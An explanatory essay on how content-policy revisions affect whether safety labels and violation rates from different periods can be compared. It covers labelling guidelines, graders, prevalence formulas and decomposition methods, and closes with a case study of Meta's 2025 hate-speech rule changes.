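# How changes in content policy affect the comparability of safety labels

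## From a written policy to a safety label and a violation rate

A safety label records whether one item, such as a social media post or an AI model's answer, breaks a written rule. Platforms and AI developers produce these labels in bulk. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest that processes more than a million items a day. Companies train filters and chatbots on such labels, and count them to report how much harmful material people see or how often a model gives a harmful answer.

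Companies also rewrite their content policies. Labels assigned before and after a rewrite reflect different rules, even when they apply to the same item, so a published violation rate can rise or fall even if the content people post, see or generate stays the same. The problem of comparability is knowing when old and new safety labels, and the rates calculated from them, can still be compared.

### The chain from policy to label

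Safety labels and violation rates are based on a content policy, the written rules on which content or model behaviour a company does not allow. The public text tends to be general. In 2020, for example, Facebook defined hate speech as anything that directly attacks people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race, religious affiliation or disability (Kantor, 2020, *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*). To label a real comment, a reviewer needs more detail, such as whether mockery or a quotation counts as an attack.

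The answers go into a second, more detailed document, the labelling guideline, which contains definitions, examples and instructions for hard cases. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest's staff turn broad community guidelines into detailed internal enforcement policies in this way. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Spotify, describes a similar hierarchy of platform-wide rules, product-specific policies and annotation guidelines. The policy and the guideline as they stood at a stated time together form a policy version. People or models then apply that version to single items, each time labelling the item as violating or not, and usually assigning a category such as "hate speech" or "self-harm".

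Even a detailed rule leaves room for disagreement. Yang and Crosier Samuel describe a Harvard class on content policy that discussed a Facebook post showing the Nazi leader Joseph Goebbels with a quotation from him. Moderators had removed the post under a rule against praising or supporting dangerous organisations. On appeal, users argued that it criticised false information and drew a lesson from history. The students split almost evenly on whether it should be allowed. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews such decisions, ruled that it should be.

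Because labellers disagree, companies need a standard to check them against. The usual one is a gold set, a small set of items that experts have labelled with care. With it, Tian and colleagues separate two properties that are easy to confuse. Reliability is agreement among labellers, which they measure with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which the labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two reviewers who agree on 90% of items, where chance alone would give 80%, have a kappa of 0.5. Correctness is agreement with the gold set. Reviewers who agree with one another but not with the gold set have probably all misread the policy in the same way. The gold set is correct only relative to the policy version the experts used, so an edit to the policy can make some of the gold labels wrong.

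Models called graders now do much of the safety labelling. Pinterest's grader receives the item, an expert-reviewed policy description and a set of instructions, and returns a label with a short reason and a confidence score. When OpenAI tested GPT-5, it also had language models check each answer for unsafe output under the relevant company policy.

The labels are then used for training and measurement. In the traditional pipeline that Palla and colleagues describe, engineers show a classifier many labelled examples and adjust its weights until its outputs match the labels, so the finished classifier reflects the version of the policy used to label those examples. Chatbot developers do something similar in refusal training, where examples show the model which requests to decline and which to answer. For measurement, someone labels a sample and reports the violation rate, which is the share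 of items in the sample that violate the policy.

### One comment under two policy versions

Suppose a town is arguing over public money for religious schools, and a resident comments on a news story: "The people in that church are parasites. Not one more penny for their schools."

Version 1 of an invented policy bans attacks on people because of their religion, and its guideline says that comparing them to parasites, vermin or disease is an attack in any context. A reviewer labels the comment violating, category hate speech. Version 2 keeps the ban but exempts arguments about laws, budgets and elections, unless the speaker calls for violence or for driving the group out. The comment is about a budget and calls for neither, so a second reviewer labels it not violating. Both reviewers applied their version of the policy correctly. If the comment is in the gold set, the experts' label changes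 too, and a reviewer who still works from version 1 is marked wrong.

This difference affects both training and measurement. A classifier trained on the version 1 label will tend to flag comments like this one, while a classifier trained on the version 2 label will tend to let them pass. For a chatbot, a training example in which the resident asks for help making the comment punchier would show a refusal under version 1 and an edited comment under version 2. In measurement, the comment adds to the number of violations only under version 1.

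### Kinds of edit

An added exemption is one of several ways to change a policy. The examples below are invented.

| Edit | Example | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Widening a definition | "Attack" now includes stereotypes as well as insults | Allowed items become violating |
| Narrowing a definition | "Attack" no longer includes mockery of a group's customs | Violating items become allowed |
| Adding an exemption | Insults in a budget debate are acceptable | Violating items become allowed |
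| Moving a severity threshold | One mild insult used to be enough; now only dehumanising language is | Verdicts, in either direction |
| Adding a category | A new rule covers fake nude images | Verdicts, or only the category if an older rule already applied |
| Splitting a category | "Abuse" becomes "hate" and "harassment" | The category |
| Merging categories | "Self-harm" and "eating disorders" become one | The category |
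| Renaming a category | "Hate speech" becomes "hateful conduct" | The name |

Only a pure renaming leaves every label unchanged except for its name. A clean split or merger of categories doesn't change which items count as violations, so the overall violation rate stays the same, but the rates for the affected categories can no longer be compared directly over time. A merger is easier to correct for, because analysts can add the old categories together. After a split, they can't tell from the old label "abuse" alone whether an item belongs under "hate" or "harassment".

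Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, counts each enforcement action under a single primary violation, typically of the most severe standard, according to its *Content actioned* page. Adding a more severe category can therefore reduce the count in an older one, even though every item still violates the policy.

Real policy edits usually combine reorganization with changes to what counts as a violation. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced a streamlined definition of "Violence Inducing Entities" and moved enforcement against violence-inducing conspiracy networks under another policy. These appear to be organizational changes. But the same notice said that content about Antifa and QAnon, a conspiracy movement, would be removed only if it came with signals of a threat, a condition that directly affects whether content is judged a violation.

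Labels can also change while the published policy stays the same, so comparing versions of the policy won't reveal every change. In the same report, Meta's estimate of the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changed review workflows, which affect how reviewers label the samples.

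### Why policies change

Some policy edits follow changes in what people post. Kantor pointed out that harmless words can become slurs. Over the few years up to 2020, Facebook banned Holocaust denial, added rules on calls for violence against migrants, and extended its hate-speech policy to implicit forms such as blackface.

Other changes come from law and politics. Companies must comply with national laws, and they also respond to events and criticism. According to Yang and Crosier Samuel's summary of a guest lecture by Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy at OpenAI, platforms swing like a pendulum. A shock such as the white supremacist Unite the Right rally leads to stricter enforcement, which then leads to complaints about silenced speech. Rules can also loosen, as when Meta relaxed its hate-speech policy in January 2025.

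A product decision can be enough to change whether an answer counts as a violation. OpenAI applies stricter thresholds to users it believes are under 18, in areas that include sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance on the chatbot, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An answer that is acceptable for an adult can therefore be a violation for a teenager.

Sometimes a policy changes because its old wording was unclear. At Pinterest, a low kappa triggers a review because it suggests that the policy is ambiguous or that training has failed. Dobi and colleagues also describe how experts examine widely seen items that repeatedly turn up as violating in the daily samples. The experts decide whether the cause is a new threat, a false detection or an unclear rule, and if the rule is unclear, the policy is clarified.

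### What the published figures count

The simplest figure is the number of items removed. Meta's version, "content actioned", counts the pieces of content Meta acted on for breaking its standards, including those it covered with a warning screen instead of removing. The figure is a raw count, and it depends on the rule, how much violating content people post, how much of it Meta finds, and the unit of counting. If Meta removes a post with four photos, it counts five items on Facebook but one on Instagram. Meta gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Removing the posts adds 10 million to the count, even if detection has not improved and few people saw them.

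A percentage can also leave out the violations that a platform missed. Facebook's proactive detection rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to about 95% in 2020, by Kantor's account, but the rate is calculated only from the hate speech that Facebook removed.

Prevalence is meant to fill that gap. It estimates the violation rate as the share of all views that were of violating content, whether or not the company caught it. For July to September 2020, Kantor put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.10% to 0.11%, or 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. YouTube uses the same idea and calls it the violative view rate. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* defends counting views by arguing that a violating video that stays up for more than a day and draws 100 views may do less damage than one that reaches thousands of people in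 the few hours before its removal.

Dobi and colleagues write the measure for a single day as

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views of item $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the item violates the policy in effect on that day and 0 if it does not. The policy version enters the formula only through $Y_j$. Take 10,000 views, of which 10 went to violating comments under version 1 of the invented policy. If four of the 10 were views of the church comment and others like it, version 2 brings prevalence down from 0.10% to 0.06%, on identical views of identical comments. A widened policy works the other way, and Google's *Transparency Report* warns readers that YouTube's rate will increase if the guidelines expand to cover a new type of content. Separating such a policy effect from a real change in behaviour takes more than the two published percentages.

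Labelling errors add to the difficulty because violations are so rare. If the true prevalence is $\theta$, and a grader catches a share $r$ of the violating views and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the measured prevalence is $r\theta + f(1-\theta)$. With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is about 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. Dobi and colleagues find that the false alarms are typically borderline content and rarely harmless. A small policy edit is also most likely to change the labels of borderline items, so the effects of grader mistakes and rule changes can be hard to tell apart in the measured prevalence.

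AI developers mostly publish a different figure, the share of test prompts that a model answers acceptably, as judged by a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 calls this the harmless response rate and reports it for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model scored 94.67% without a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, and 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, where one accompanies every conversation. A model could reach 100% by refusing everything, so Anthropic also reports an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model declined. This rate was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. In its tests of longer exchanges, Anthropic scores each conversation as a whole, and a single bad turn makes it a failure.

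MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* converts the percentage of responses that violate its standard into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

A score of 95% on any of these tests does not mean that 5% of a model's everyday answers are harmful, because developers choose the prompts, often for their difficulty. OpenAI built its main test set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A new set of prompts can therefore change the score as easily as a new policy can.

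The violation rate also depends on where the policy draws the line between acceptable and violating answers. Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, when both ran without a system prompt, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one test, the model refused to name an injection dose but then gave details on how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively, and it flagged many such answers for their procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use. Under a policy that exempts harm-reduction advice, a grader could pass many of the same answers, and the model's score would rise without any change to the model.

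## What makes two safety labels or rates comparable

A safety label depends on three things, which can be written as the inputs of a function:

$$y = L(x, v, g)$$

The item is $x$, the policy version is $v$, and the labeller is $g$, which can be a person, a review team or a grader. The output $y$ is the verdict. For the comment about the church and its schools, $y$ is "violating, hate speech" under version 1 and "not violating" under version 2, although $x$ is the same.

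Two labels are comparable when the same labeller assigned both under the same policy version, or when the effect of any difference in version or labeller is known. The effect is known if someone can say, exactly or within a margin of error, which label the first item would have received from the second item's labeller and policy version. Any remaining difference between the labels then comes from the items. Matching labels need the same check, because a comment labelled "not violating" under one version might violate the other.

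For labels to be comparable, labellers also have to see the same information each time. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) point out that the label for a chatbot's answer may depend on whether the labeller also sees the user's question.

Rates depend on further choices, such as which population to sample. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues describe a measurement as the amount of a concept in instances from a population, and suggest comparing two measurements by finding where they differ. For example, a team that estimates the prevalence of stereotyping in everyday use from prompts written to provoke bad answers will greatly overestimate it.

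Two rates can also differ because they summarize the same labels differently. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 45.4%, 50.4% and 58.3% for one set of 700 model outputs, with the same verdict on each output. The 45.4% rate averages over clusters of outputs and excludes a group of "near-domain" responses. The 50.4% rate also excludes that group but counts every output separately. The 58.3% rate includes the group.

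### Four reasons for a rate to move

A violation rate can change because of a change in the content, the policy, the labeller or the sample. The test for each cause varies that factor and keeps the other three the same.

| What changed | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Content or behaviour | A new model gives fewer harmful answers | Apply one version, with one labeller, to samples drawn in the same way from both periods |
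| Policy version | A new exemption | Apply both versions to the same items, with one labeller |
| Labeller | A grader replaces human reviewers | Have both labellers apply one version to the same items |
| Sample | A test set gains harder prompts | Run one model on both test sets, with one version and one labeller |

Pinterest runs several of these tests. To measure the effect of a policy edit, Tian and colleagues have experts relabel the gold set under the new version, then count how many items moved from each old label to each new one. To check the grader, they periodically run it with the same prompt on the same version of the gold set. Because the items and policy haven't changed, a significant shift in the results points to a technical fault, such as a bug or an altered software component. They also test the grader on the newest gold items, where a drop in quality suggests that people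 have begun posting content it can't label well.

Pinterest deliberately fills its gold set with rare content and edge cases, so the share of gold items whose labels change when the policy changes is not the share that would change on the platform. Estimating the policy's effect on prevalence requires a sample of what people saw.

When the labeller differs, a correction can sometimes restore comparability. From a grader's catch rate $r$ and false alarm rate $f$, Dobi and colleagues recover the true prevalence $\theta$ behind a measured prevalence $\theta^{(L)}$ with a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

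$$\theta = \frac{\theta^{(L)} - f}{r - f}$$

Both error rates are specific to one version of the policy, however, so after an edit someone has to estimate them again from items that experts have labelled under the new text.

Using the same grader does not guarantee a fair comparison, because its errors can depend on what it is judging. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two AI systems that both produce violating answers half the time. A grader labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet it reports a violation rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if the grader catches 90% of the first system's violations and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable answers, but catches 76% of the second system's violations and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable answers.

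They conclude more generally that using the same procedure twice is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If developers include a test's questions in a new model's training data, for example, the same test no longer measures the same thing. A company can also validly compare toxic speech in English and French using different instructions, as long as both sets apply the same definition.

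### Changed inputs and changed rules

Machine-learning researchers have a related distinction. They call a change over time in the data that a model must handle concept drift. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define a concept as the joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, and drift as any change in that distribution. The overall frequency of each label is

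$$P(Y) = \sum_x P(Y \mid x)\,P(x)$$

so it can't move unless the mix of inputs, $P(X)$, or the relation between inputs and labels, $P(Y \mid X)$, moves. A wave of insults after an election changes $P(X)$. A new exemption for budget debates changes $P(Y \mid X)$, which Webb and colleagues call class drift. Their own example is close to a policy edit: when tax law changes, so do the characteristics of a taxpayer who complies with it.

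The machine-learning terms fit policy changes imperfectly, for two reasons. First, replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one also changes $P(Y \mid X)$, so the terms group policy changes with labeller changes, which a safety team has to separate. Second, $P(Y \mid X)$ can change without anyone choosing to change it. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) gives the example of a person whose taste in recommendations varies with mood. That person can't judge new films by a past mood. The paper contrasts such cases with "criterion drift", in which the data stay the same and the learning objective changes because of the algorithm's own choices. A policy edit is also a choice, made by the company. It has a date, and the old text usually survives, so a labeller can still apply the old rule to new items.

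The disagreement share, the share of items that two policy versions label differently, also has a counterpart in this literature. Earlier researchers measured the severity of drift as the proportion of possible inputs whose label changes. Webb and colleagues object that one such measure is unclear when the inputs change too, because the result depends on which period's inputs one uses. The disagreement share has the same problem. An exemption for election debates affects many comments in October and few in January, so a disagreement share needs to be reported with the date and sample used to calculate it.

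### Two ways to split a reported change

Let $R(t,v)$ be the violation rate for the items of period $t$ under policy version $v$, with the same labeller and sampling method throughout. For $N_t$ items,

$$R(t,v) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{x \in t} L(x,v)$$

where $L(x,v)$ is 1 if the item violates version $v$ and 0 if it does not. A company that edits its policy between two reports publishes $R(1,\text{old})$ and then $R(2,\text{new})$. The period and the version have both changed, so the difference combines a behaviour effect with a policy effect.

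Separating them takes a third figure. One candidate is $R(2,\text{old})$, the rate for period 2 under the old policy. Subtracting it and adding it back gives

$$R(2,\text{new}) - R(1,\text{old}) = \underbrace{[R(2,\text{old}) - R(1,\text{old})]}_{\text{behaviour, old rule}} + \underbrace{[R(2,\text{new}) - R(2,\text{old})]}_{\text{policy, period 2}}$$

The other candidate is $R(1,\text{new})$, the rate for period 1 under the new policy:

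$$R(2,\text{new}) - R(1,\text{old}) = \underbrace{[R(2,\text{new}) - R(1,\text{new})]}_{\text{behaviour, new rule}} + \underbrace{[R(1,\text{new}) - R(1,\text{old})]}_{\text{policy, period 1}}$$

Both equations are exact, and both keep the policy version fixed while they measure behaviour. They can still give different answers.

### An example with 10,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in each of two periods. In period 1, 100 answers are of type A and 200 are of type B. In period 2, 150 are of type A and 100 are of type B. No answer belongs to both types. The old policy forbids both types, and the new policy forbids only A.

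| | Old policy (A and B) | New policy (A only) |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Period 2 | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The company reports a violation rate of 3.0% and then 1.5%, so the rate appears to have halved. Under the old rule, behaviour improved only from 3.0% to 2.5%, and the other 1.0 point of the reported fall is the policy effect in period 2. Under the new rule, behaviour got worse, from 1.0% to 1.5%, but the policy effect of 2.0 points in period 1 outweighs the increase.

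Chance is unlikely to explain either change. Both are 0.5 points, and if the 10,000 answers were a random sample from each period, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.45 points for the change under the old rule and 0.31 points for the change under the new one.

The two behaviour effects differ by 1.0 point, which equals the fall in type B. That fall counts as an improvement under the old rule but doesn't affect the rate under the new one. The two splits agree only when the edit changes the rate by the same number of points in both periods. Here the edit lowers the rate by 2.0 points in period 1 and 1.0 point in period 2, because the answers it exempts became rarer.

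Whether violations became rarer depends on which answers count as violations. Among the same 20,000 answers, type A became more common, while types A and B combined became rarer. More data won't settle which split shows the real trend, because the disagreement is over whether B should count as a violation.

Which rule to use for a comparison can depend on the reader's purpose. A regulator checking whether the company kept a promise it made under the old policy needs the old rule. A parent who wants to know how often the chatbot now does what the company forbids needs the new one. Someone who considers B harmful regardless of the company's view will want separate counts for A and B.

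Economists have had the same difficulty for decades with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a 1973 method that divides a gap between two groups, such as a wage gap, into a part due to the groups' characteristics and a remainder. The result depends on which group serves as the reference. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested how much this choice matters using records of deaths in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences in condition at admission added 2.1 points to the gap when women were the reference group but reduced it by 0.7 points when men were, although the reduction was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The study also examined 139 subsets of the data with five statistical models, and under each model,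 changing the reference group reversed the sign of this contribution in at least one subset.

Averaging the two answers is a common remedy, but Quintero and colleagues warn that it hides information when the signs are opposite. In the chatbot example, −0.5 and +0.5 average to zero, so a report based on the average would show no change in behaviour even though type A rose by half and type B fell by half. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both directions.

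Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, prefers a three-part version that lists the joint effect of the two changes separately. For the chatbot, the parts are a behaviour effect of −0.5 points, a policy effect of −2.0 points and a joint effect of +1.0 point. She compares the joint effect to a cup of instant coffee, which takes both powder and water, so crediting either one alone for the pleasure is arbitrary. In her data on marriages in Romania between 1977 and 1992, the estimated effect of people's preferences for a partner with the same education changes from negative to positive if the joint effect is counted as part of it.

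Her version shows the problem and does not assume an order of events. But it still measures the separate behaviour effect under the old rule, so a reader who sees only the −0.5 will miss the increase in type A. Publishing all four rates in the table avoids this.

A company that has kept its items can obtain $R(2,\text{old})$ and $R(1,\text{new})$ by relabelling a sample of them. This gives safety teams an advantage over economists such as Quintero and colleagues, who have to estimate the missing figure with a statistical model because no one can give one group of patients another group's medical history.

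### How a new category moves an average

Many safety tests report a score for each category and then a weighted average, $\sum_k w_k s_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight of category $k$ and $s_k$ is its score. The average can change because the scores change, or because the list of categories and their weights change.

Adding a category to a test can change a model's average score even when its answers to the original prompts, and the verdicts on them, stay the same. For example, a model might answer 98 of 100 weapons prompts and 90 of 100 abuse prompts acceptably, so the average of the two categories is 94%. If the company then adds 100 prompts about fake nude images and the model answers 70 of them acceptably, the average falls to 86%.

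Splitting a category can have a similar effect, even when no prompts are added. Suppose the company divides "abuse" into 50 prompts on hate, of which the model answers 49 acceptably, and 50 on harassment, of which it answers 41 acceptably. The category scores are now 98%, 98% and 82%. Their average, which gives each category equal weight, falls to 92.7% because the former "abuse" prompts now count for two-thirds of it instead of half. The share of all prompts answered acceptably is still 188 out of 200, or 94%.

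A model may score low in a new category because the prompts are harder, not because the model is worse in that area. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues note that test designers rarely match the difficulty of prompts across categories. An AI developer that adds a category to the tests in its system card can avoid showing a false trend by also reporting the average for the categories that both releases share, with the same prompts and weights.

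### "The policy changed, so the labels cannot be compared"

This argument sounds decisive, and it would spare everyone the work of relabelling. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. The two sets of labels come from different policy versions.
2. The edit changed the verdicts.
3. Changed verdicts make the rates incomparable.
4. No one can find out how large the effect was.

Whether two labels or rates are comparable depends on the version of the policy that labellers actually applied. A change in the published text is weak evidence that this version changed, because reviewers may start to use a new guideline weeks after the announcement. They may also change how they work while the text stays the same, as Meta's reviewers did before the company's estimate for nudity on Instagram rose.

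A policy change alters the verdicts on only some items. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small language model that labels content according to a written policy, describes labelling the same material under two wordings of one policy. Clear-cut cases received the same verdict under both, so the developers could concentrate on the ambiguous ones. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that keeps a library of past cases. After a policy revision, keyword and similarity searches find the cases that the new rule might affect, and moderators update only those whose verdict or reasoning has changed. The other labels remain usable, provided that the search has not missed any affected cases.

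A policy edit can affect comparability even when both versions label most items alike. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared the labels that two models gave to posts from the social network Bluesky as the policy instructions became more detailed. Most labels stayed the same, and the changes were mainly between related ones, such as different kinds of adult content, or "rude", "threat" and "intolerance". Even these shifts alter the rates for the categories involved. The experiment added detail to the instructions, so it is a poor guide to the effect of an edit that forbids or allows something new.

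The larger problem is that violations are rare. In the chatbot example, the two policies agree on 98% of answers in period 1 and 99% in period 2, but the trend still reverses. Nearly all of that agreement is on answers that no one would think of forbidding. Disagreement on 1% of answers is very large compared with a violation rate of 1.5%.

Still, some conclusions about rates hold even when verdicts change. The policy effect in a period can't be larger than the disagreement share for that period. In the example, the new policy's rate in period 2 is 1.5% and the versions disagree on 1.0% of answers, so the old policy's rate must be between 0.5% and 2.5%. Even the upper end is below the old policy's 3.0% in period 1, so the rate fell under the old policy. Whether it also fell under the new policy is unclear. The versions disagree on 2.0% of answers in period 1, so the new policy's rate for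 that period could be anywhere from 1.0% to 5.0%, a range that includes the 1.5% of period 2.

The direction of a policy edit is sometimes enough to show whether violations became more or less common. Suppose a new policy only removes prohibitions, and the reported rate rises from 3.0% in period 1 to 3.2% in period 2. Under the old policy, the rate in period 2 would have been at least 3.2%. Under the new policy, the rate in period 1 would have been at most 3.0%. Violations therefore became more common under either version. By the same logic, a fall after an edit that only adds prohibitions is an improvement under both. A fall after a loosening, as with the chatbot, is ambiguous, and so is a rise after a tightening.

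Without such a bound, it is risky to assume that a trend keeps its direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* checked this for its three ways of averaging. The slope relating intervention strength to misalignment rate was 2.21, 2.56 or 2.97, and it was reliably above zero each time. In the chatbot example, the trend's direction depends on the policy version. Using a single conversion ratio is also risky there, because the new policy counts one third of the old violations in period 1 and three fifths in period 2.

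The effect of a policy change on safety labels is unknowable if the company has deleted the items or lost the old guideline, and if nothing else limits how many labels could have changed. Otherwise, the labels can be compared once someone relabels a sample.

### Correcting labels and redefining harm

Another objection is that some edits only fix mistakes. If the old labels were wrong, there is no reason to preserve a trend based on them, and treating every edit as a new definition would make wrong labels seem as valid as correct ones.

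*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a broad idea, such as demeaning speech, from an explicit definition of it, and the definition from the instruments that measure it, which include classifiers and instructions for labellers. People can then argue separately about whether the definition captures the right thing and whether the instruments follow the definition. This also separates a correction, which changes the instruments so that labels fit the existing definition better, from a redefinition, which changes the definition itself.

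Labelling guidelines contain both definitions and instructions, so knowing that they were edited isn't enough to tell whether a category was redefined or reviewers were only told to apply it differently. The size of the change in labels is only a clue. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), a new measure of an established concept should differ only slightly from existing measures, and its designers should be able to justify the differences. But correcting reviewers who had misread a rule for years could change many labels, while a redefinition might affect only a handful of posts.

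A more direct test is to have experts apply the old policy and guideline to the items whose verdict changed, without showing them the edit or the earlier labels. If they mostly reach the new verdicts, the old labels were mistakes and the edit is a correction. If they mostly reach the old verdicts, the edit is a redefinition. If they split, the old policy was ambiguous and the edit resolved the ambiguity. Preferably, the experts have not yet worked with the new version, since it might influence how they read the old one.

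If the change was a correction, the old rate was wrong by its own standard and should be replaced, and the difference counts as a labeller effect. If it was a redefinition, the old rate is still correct for the old policy, and both splits apply. If the policy was ambiguous, the old rate is better stated as a range, with one end for each reading. Companies have a reason to describe redefinitions as corrections, because it lets them replace an embarrassing figure, so the evidence for a correction should be public.

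Real policy edits can be hard to classify. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook handled posts promoting bogus COVID-19 treatments. Facebook's policy was already to remove content that leads to imminent physical harm, and the company updated its guidance to make clear that the policy covered these posts. For a treatment that everyone knew to be dangerous, such as drinking bleach, the update is a correction. For a drug whose risks emerged only later, experts applying the old guideline with the medical knowledge of the time might have left the post up. In that case, the label changed because of new medical evidence, even though the definition stayed the same and the labellers made no mistake.

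A policy may also leave it unclear whether answering a test prompt breaks the rules. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues examined ten prompts from a published safety test that were meant to elicit violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the rules for one prompt, clearly comply for two, and be borderline for seven. One of the borderline prompts asks whether the model can help build an AI system for political lobbying. Passing helpful answers to the two harmless prompts would correct an error. Any decision about the seven borderline prompts would make the policy more precise, so a model's earlier score on them was neither right nor wrong.

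Exempting the harm-reduction answers that lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score would redefine the standard rather than fix an overly strict grader. Anthropic grades that test conservatively on purpose, so the grader was applying the standard as intended.

The meaning of a word can also change while the definition of hate speech stays the same. Suppose a harmless nickname becomes a slur in 2024, and a platform adds it to the list in its hate-speech guideline. The reviewers who allowed the word in 2019 were still right to do so. The date of the post therefore has to be part of the item $x$, because a grader that receives only the text will count friendly posts from 2019 as hate speech.

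## Violation rates on social platforms after a rule change

In January 2025, Meta narrowed its hate-speech rules and cut back the automated systems that enforced them. By the third quarter of that year, it was acting on about a fifth as many hateful posts and comments on Facebook as before. It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the new rules, because the rules and the enforcement changed together.

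### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta rewrote its "hate speech" policy on 7 January and renamed it "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, judged that the rewrite significantly broadened what people may post. The table compares the February 2024 text with the newer text in Meta's *Hateful Conduct*. Both versions divide attacks into two tiers, with the more severe in Tier 1.

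| Statement | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate" a protected group | Banned | No longer listed |
| A protected group "does not exist" | Banned | No longer listed |
| Women are household objects | Banned | No longer listed |
| Gay or transgender people are mentally ill | Banned | Expressly allowed |
| Women should not serve in the army or police | Banned as economic exclusion | Expressly allowed |
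| Members of a religion are all criminals | Banned, Tier 1 | Banned, Tier 2 |
| Immigrants are all criminals | Banned, Tier 1 | Not covered |

The last two rows differ because Meta moved "basic criminality" from Tier 1 to Tier 2, an edit that someone skimming could easily mistake for reorganization. Tier 1 protects people on the basis of immigration status as well as characteristics such as religion and race, while Tier 2 leaves out immigration status. After the move, the same accusation was still a violation when aimed at Muslims but not when aimed at immigrants.

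Meta has confirmed to Australia's Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, a public inquiry, that its rules allow the claim "immigrants are criminals" (Maguire, 2026, *Meta documents on allowed 'offensive' speech scrutinized at Australian inquiry*). The rules also allow claims that transgender people don't exist and that one race is more violent than another.

The rewrite mostly loosened the rules, but it made at least one stricter. The ban on calls for political exclusion now also covers arguments for imprisoning a group.

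The Independent pointed out at the time that Meta's public text only summarises its internal rules, so deleting an example from it does not prove that moderators stopped removing such posts.

The enforcement changes affected many policies, including this one. Meta explained in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes and now required more confidence before removing a post. It had estimated that one or two of every 10 removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

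According to The Australian Jewish News' *Social media platforms on the stand*, Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, told the Royal Commission that Meta now reserves proactive detection for categories such as terrorism, organised hate and child sexual abuse material. Proactive detection finds content before any user reports it. For most other violations, Meta relies primarily on user reports.

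### A 79% fall with several possible causes

In July 2026, lawyers for the Royal Commission showed Good the effect on "content actioned", Meta's count of the items it acts on. The number of Facebook items Meta acted on for hateful conduct fell by 79%, from 5.8 million between October and December 2024 to 1.2 million between July and September 2025. On Instagram, the count fell by 73%, from 7.4 million to 2 million. Good accepted that the Facebook percentage was roughly right. He said he didn't know whether the switch to user reports explained the whole fall, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission*. When pressed for another plausible explanation, he said he didn't want to speculate.

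Leaving mistaken removals aside, the count is a product of three numbers:

$$A = H \times q \times c$$

Here $H$ is the number of items that would break the old rules, $q$ is the share of them that the current rules also forbid, and $c$ is the share of forbidden items that Meta finds and acts on. Many combinations of these values give the same total, as in these invented examples.

| Scenario | $H$ | $q$ | $c$ | Items actioned |
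|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 10 million | 100% | 58% | 5.8 million |
| Only the rules change | 10 million | 21% | 58% | 1.2 million |
| Only enforcement changes | 10 million | 100% | 12% | 1.2 million |
| Only the amount of hate changes | 2.1 million | 100% | 58% | 1.2 million |
| More hate, narrower rules, weaker enforcement | 15 million | 40% | 20% | 1.2 million |

In the last row, people post 50% more hate and the count still falls by 79%.

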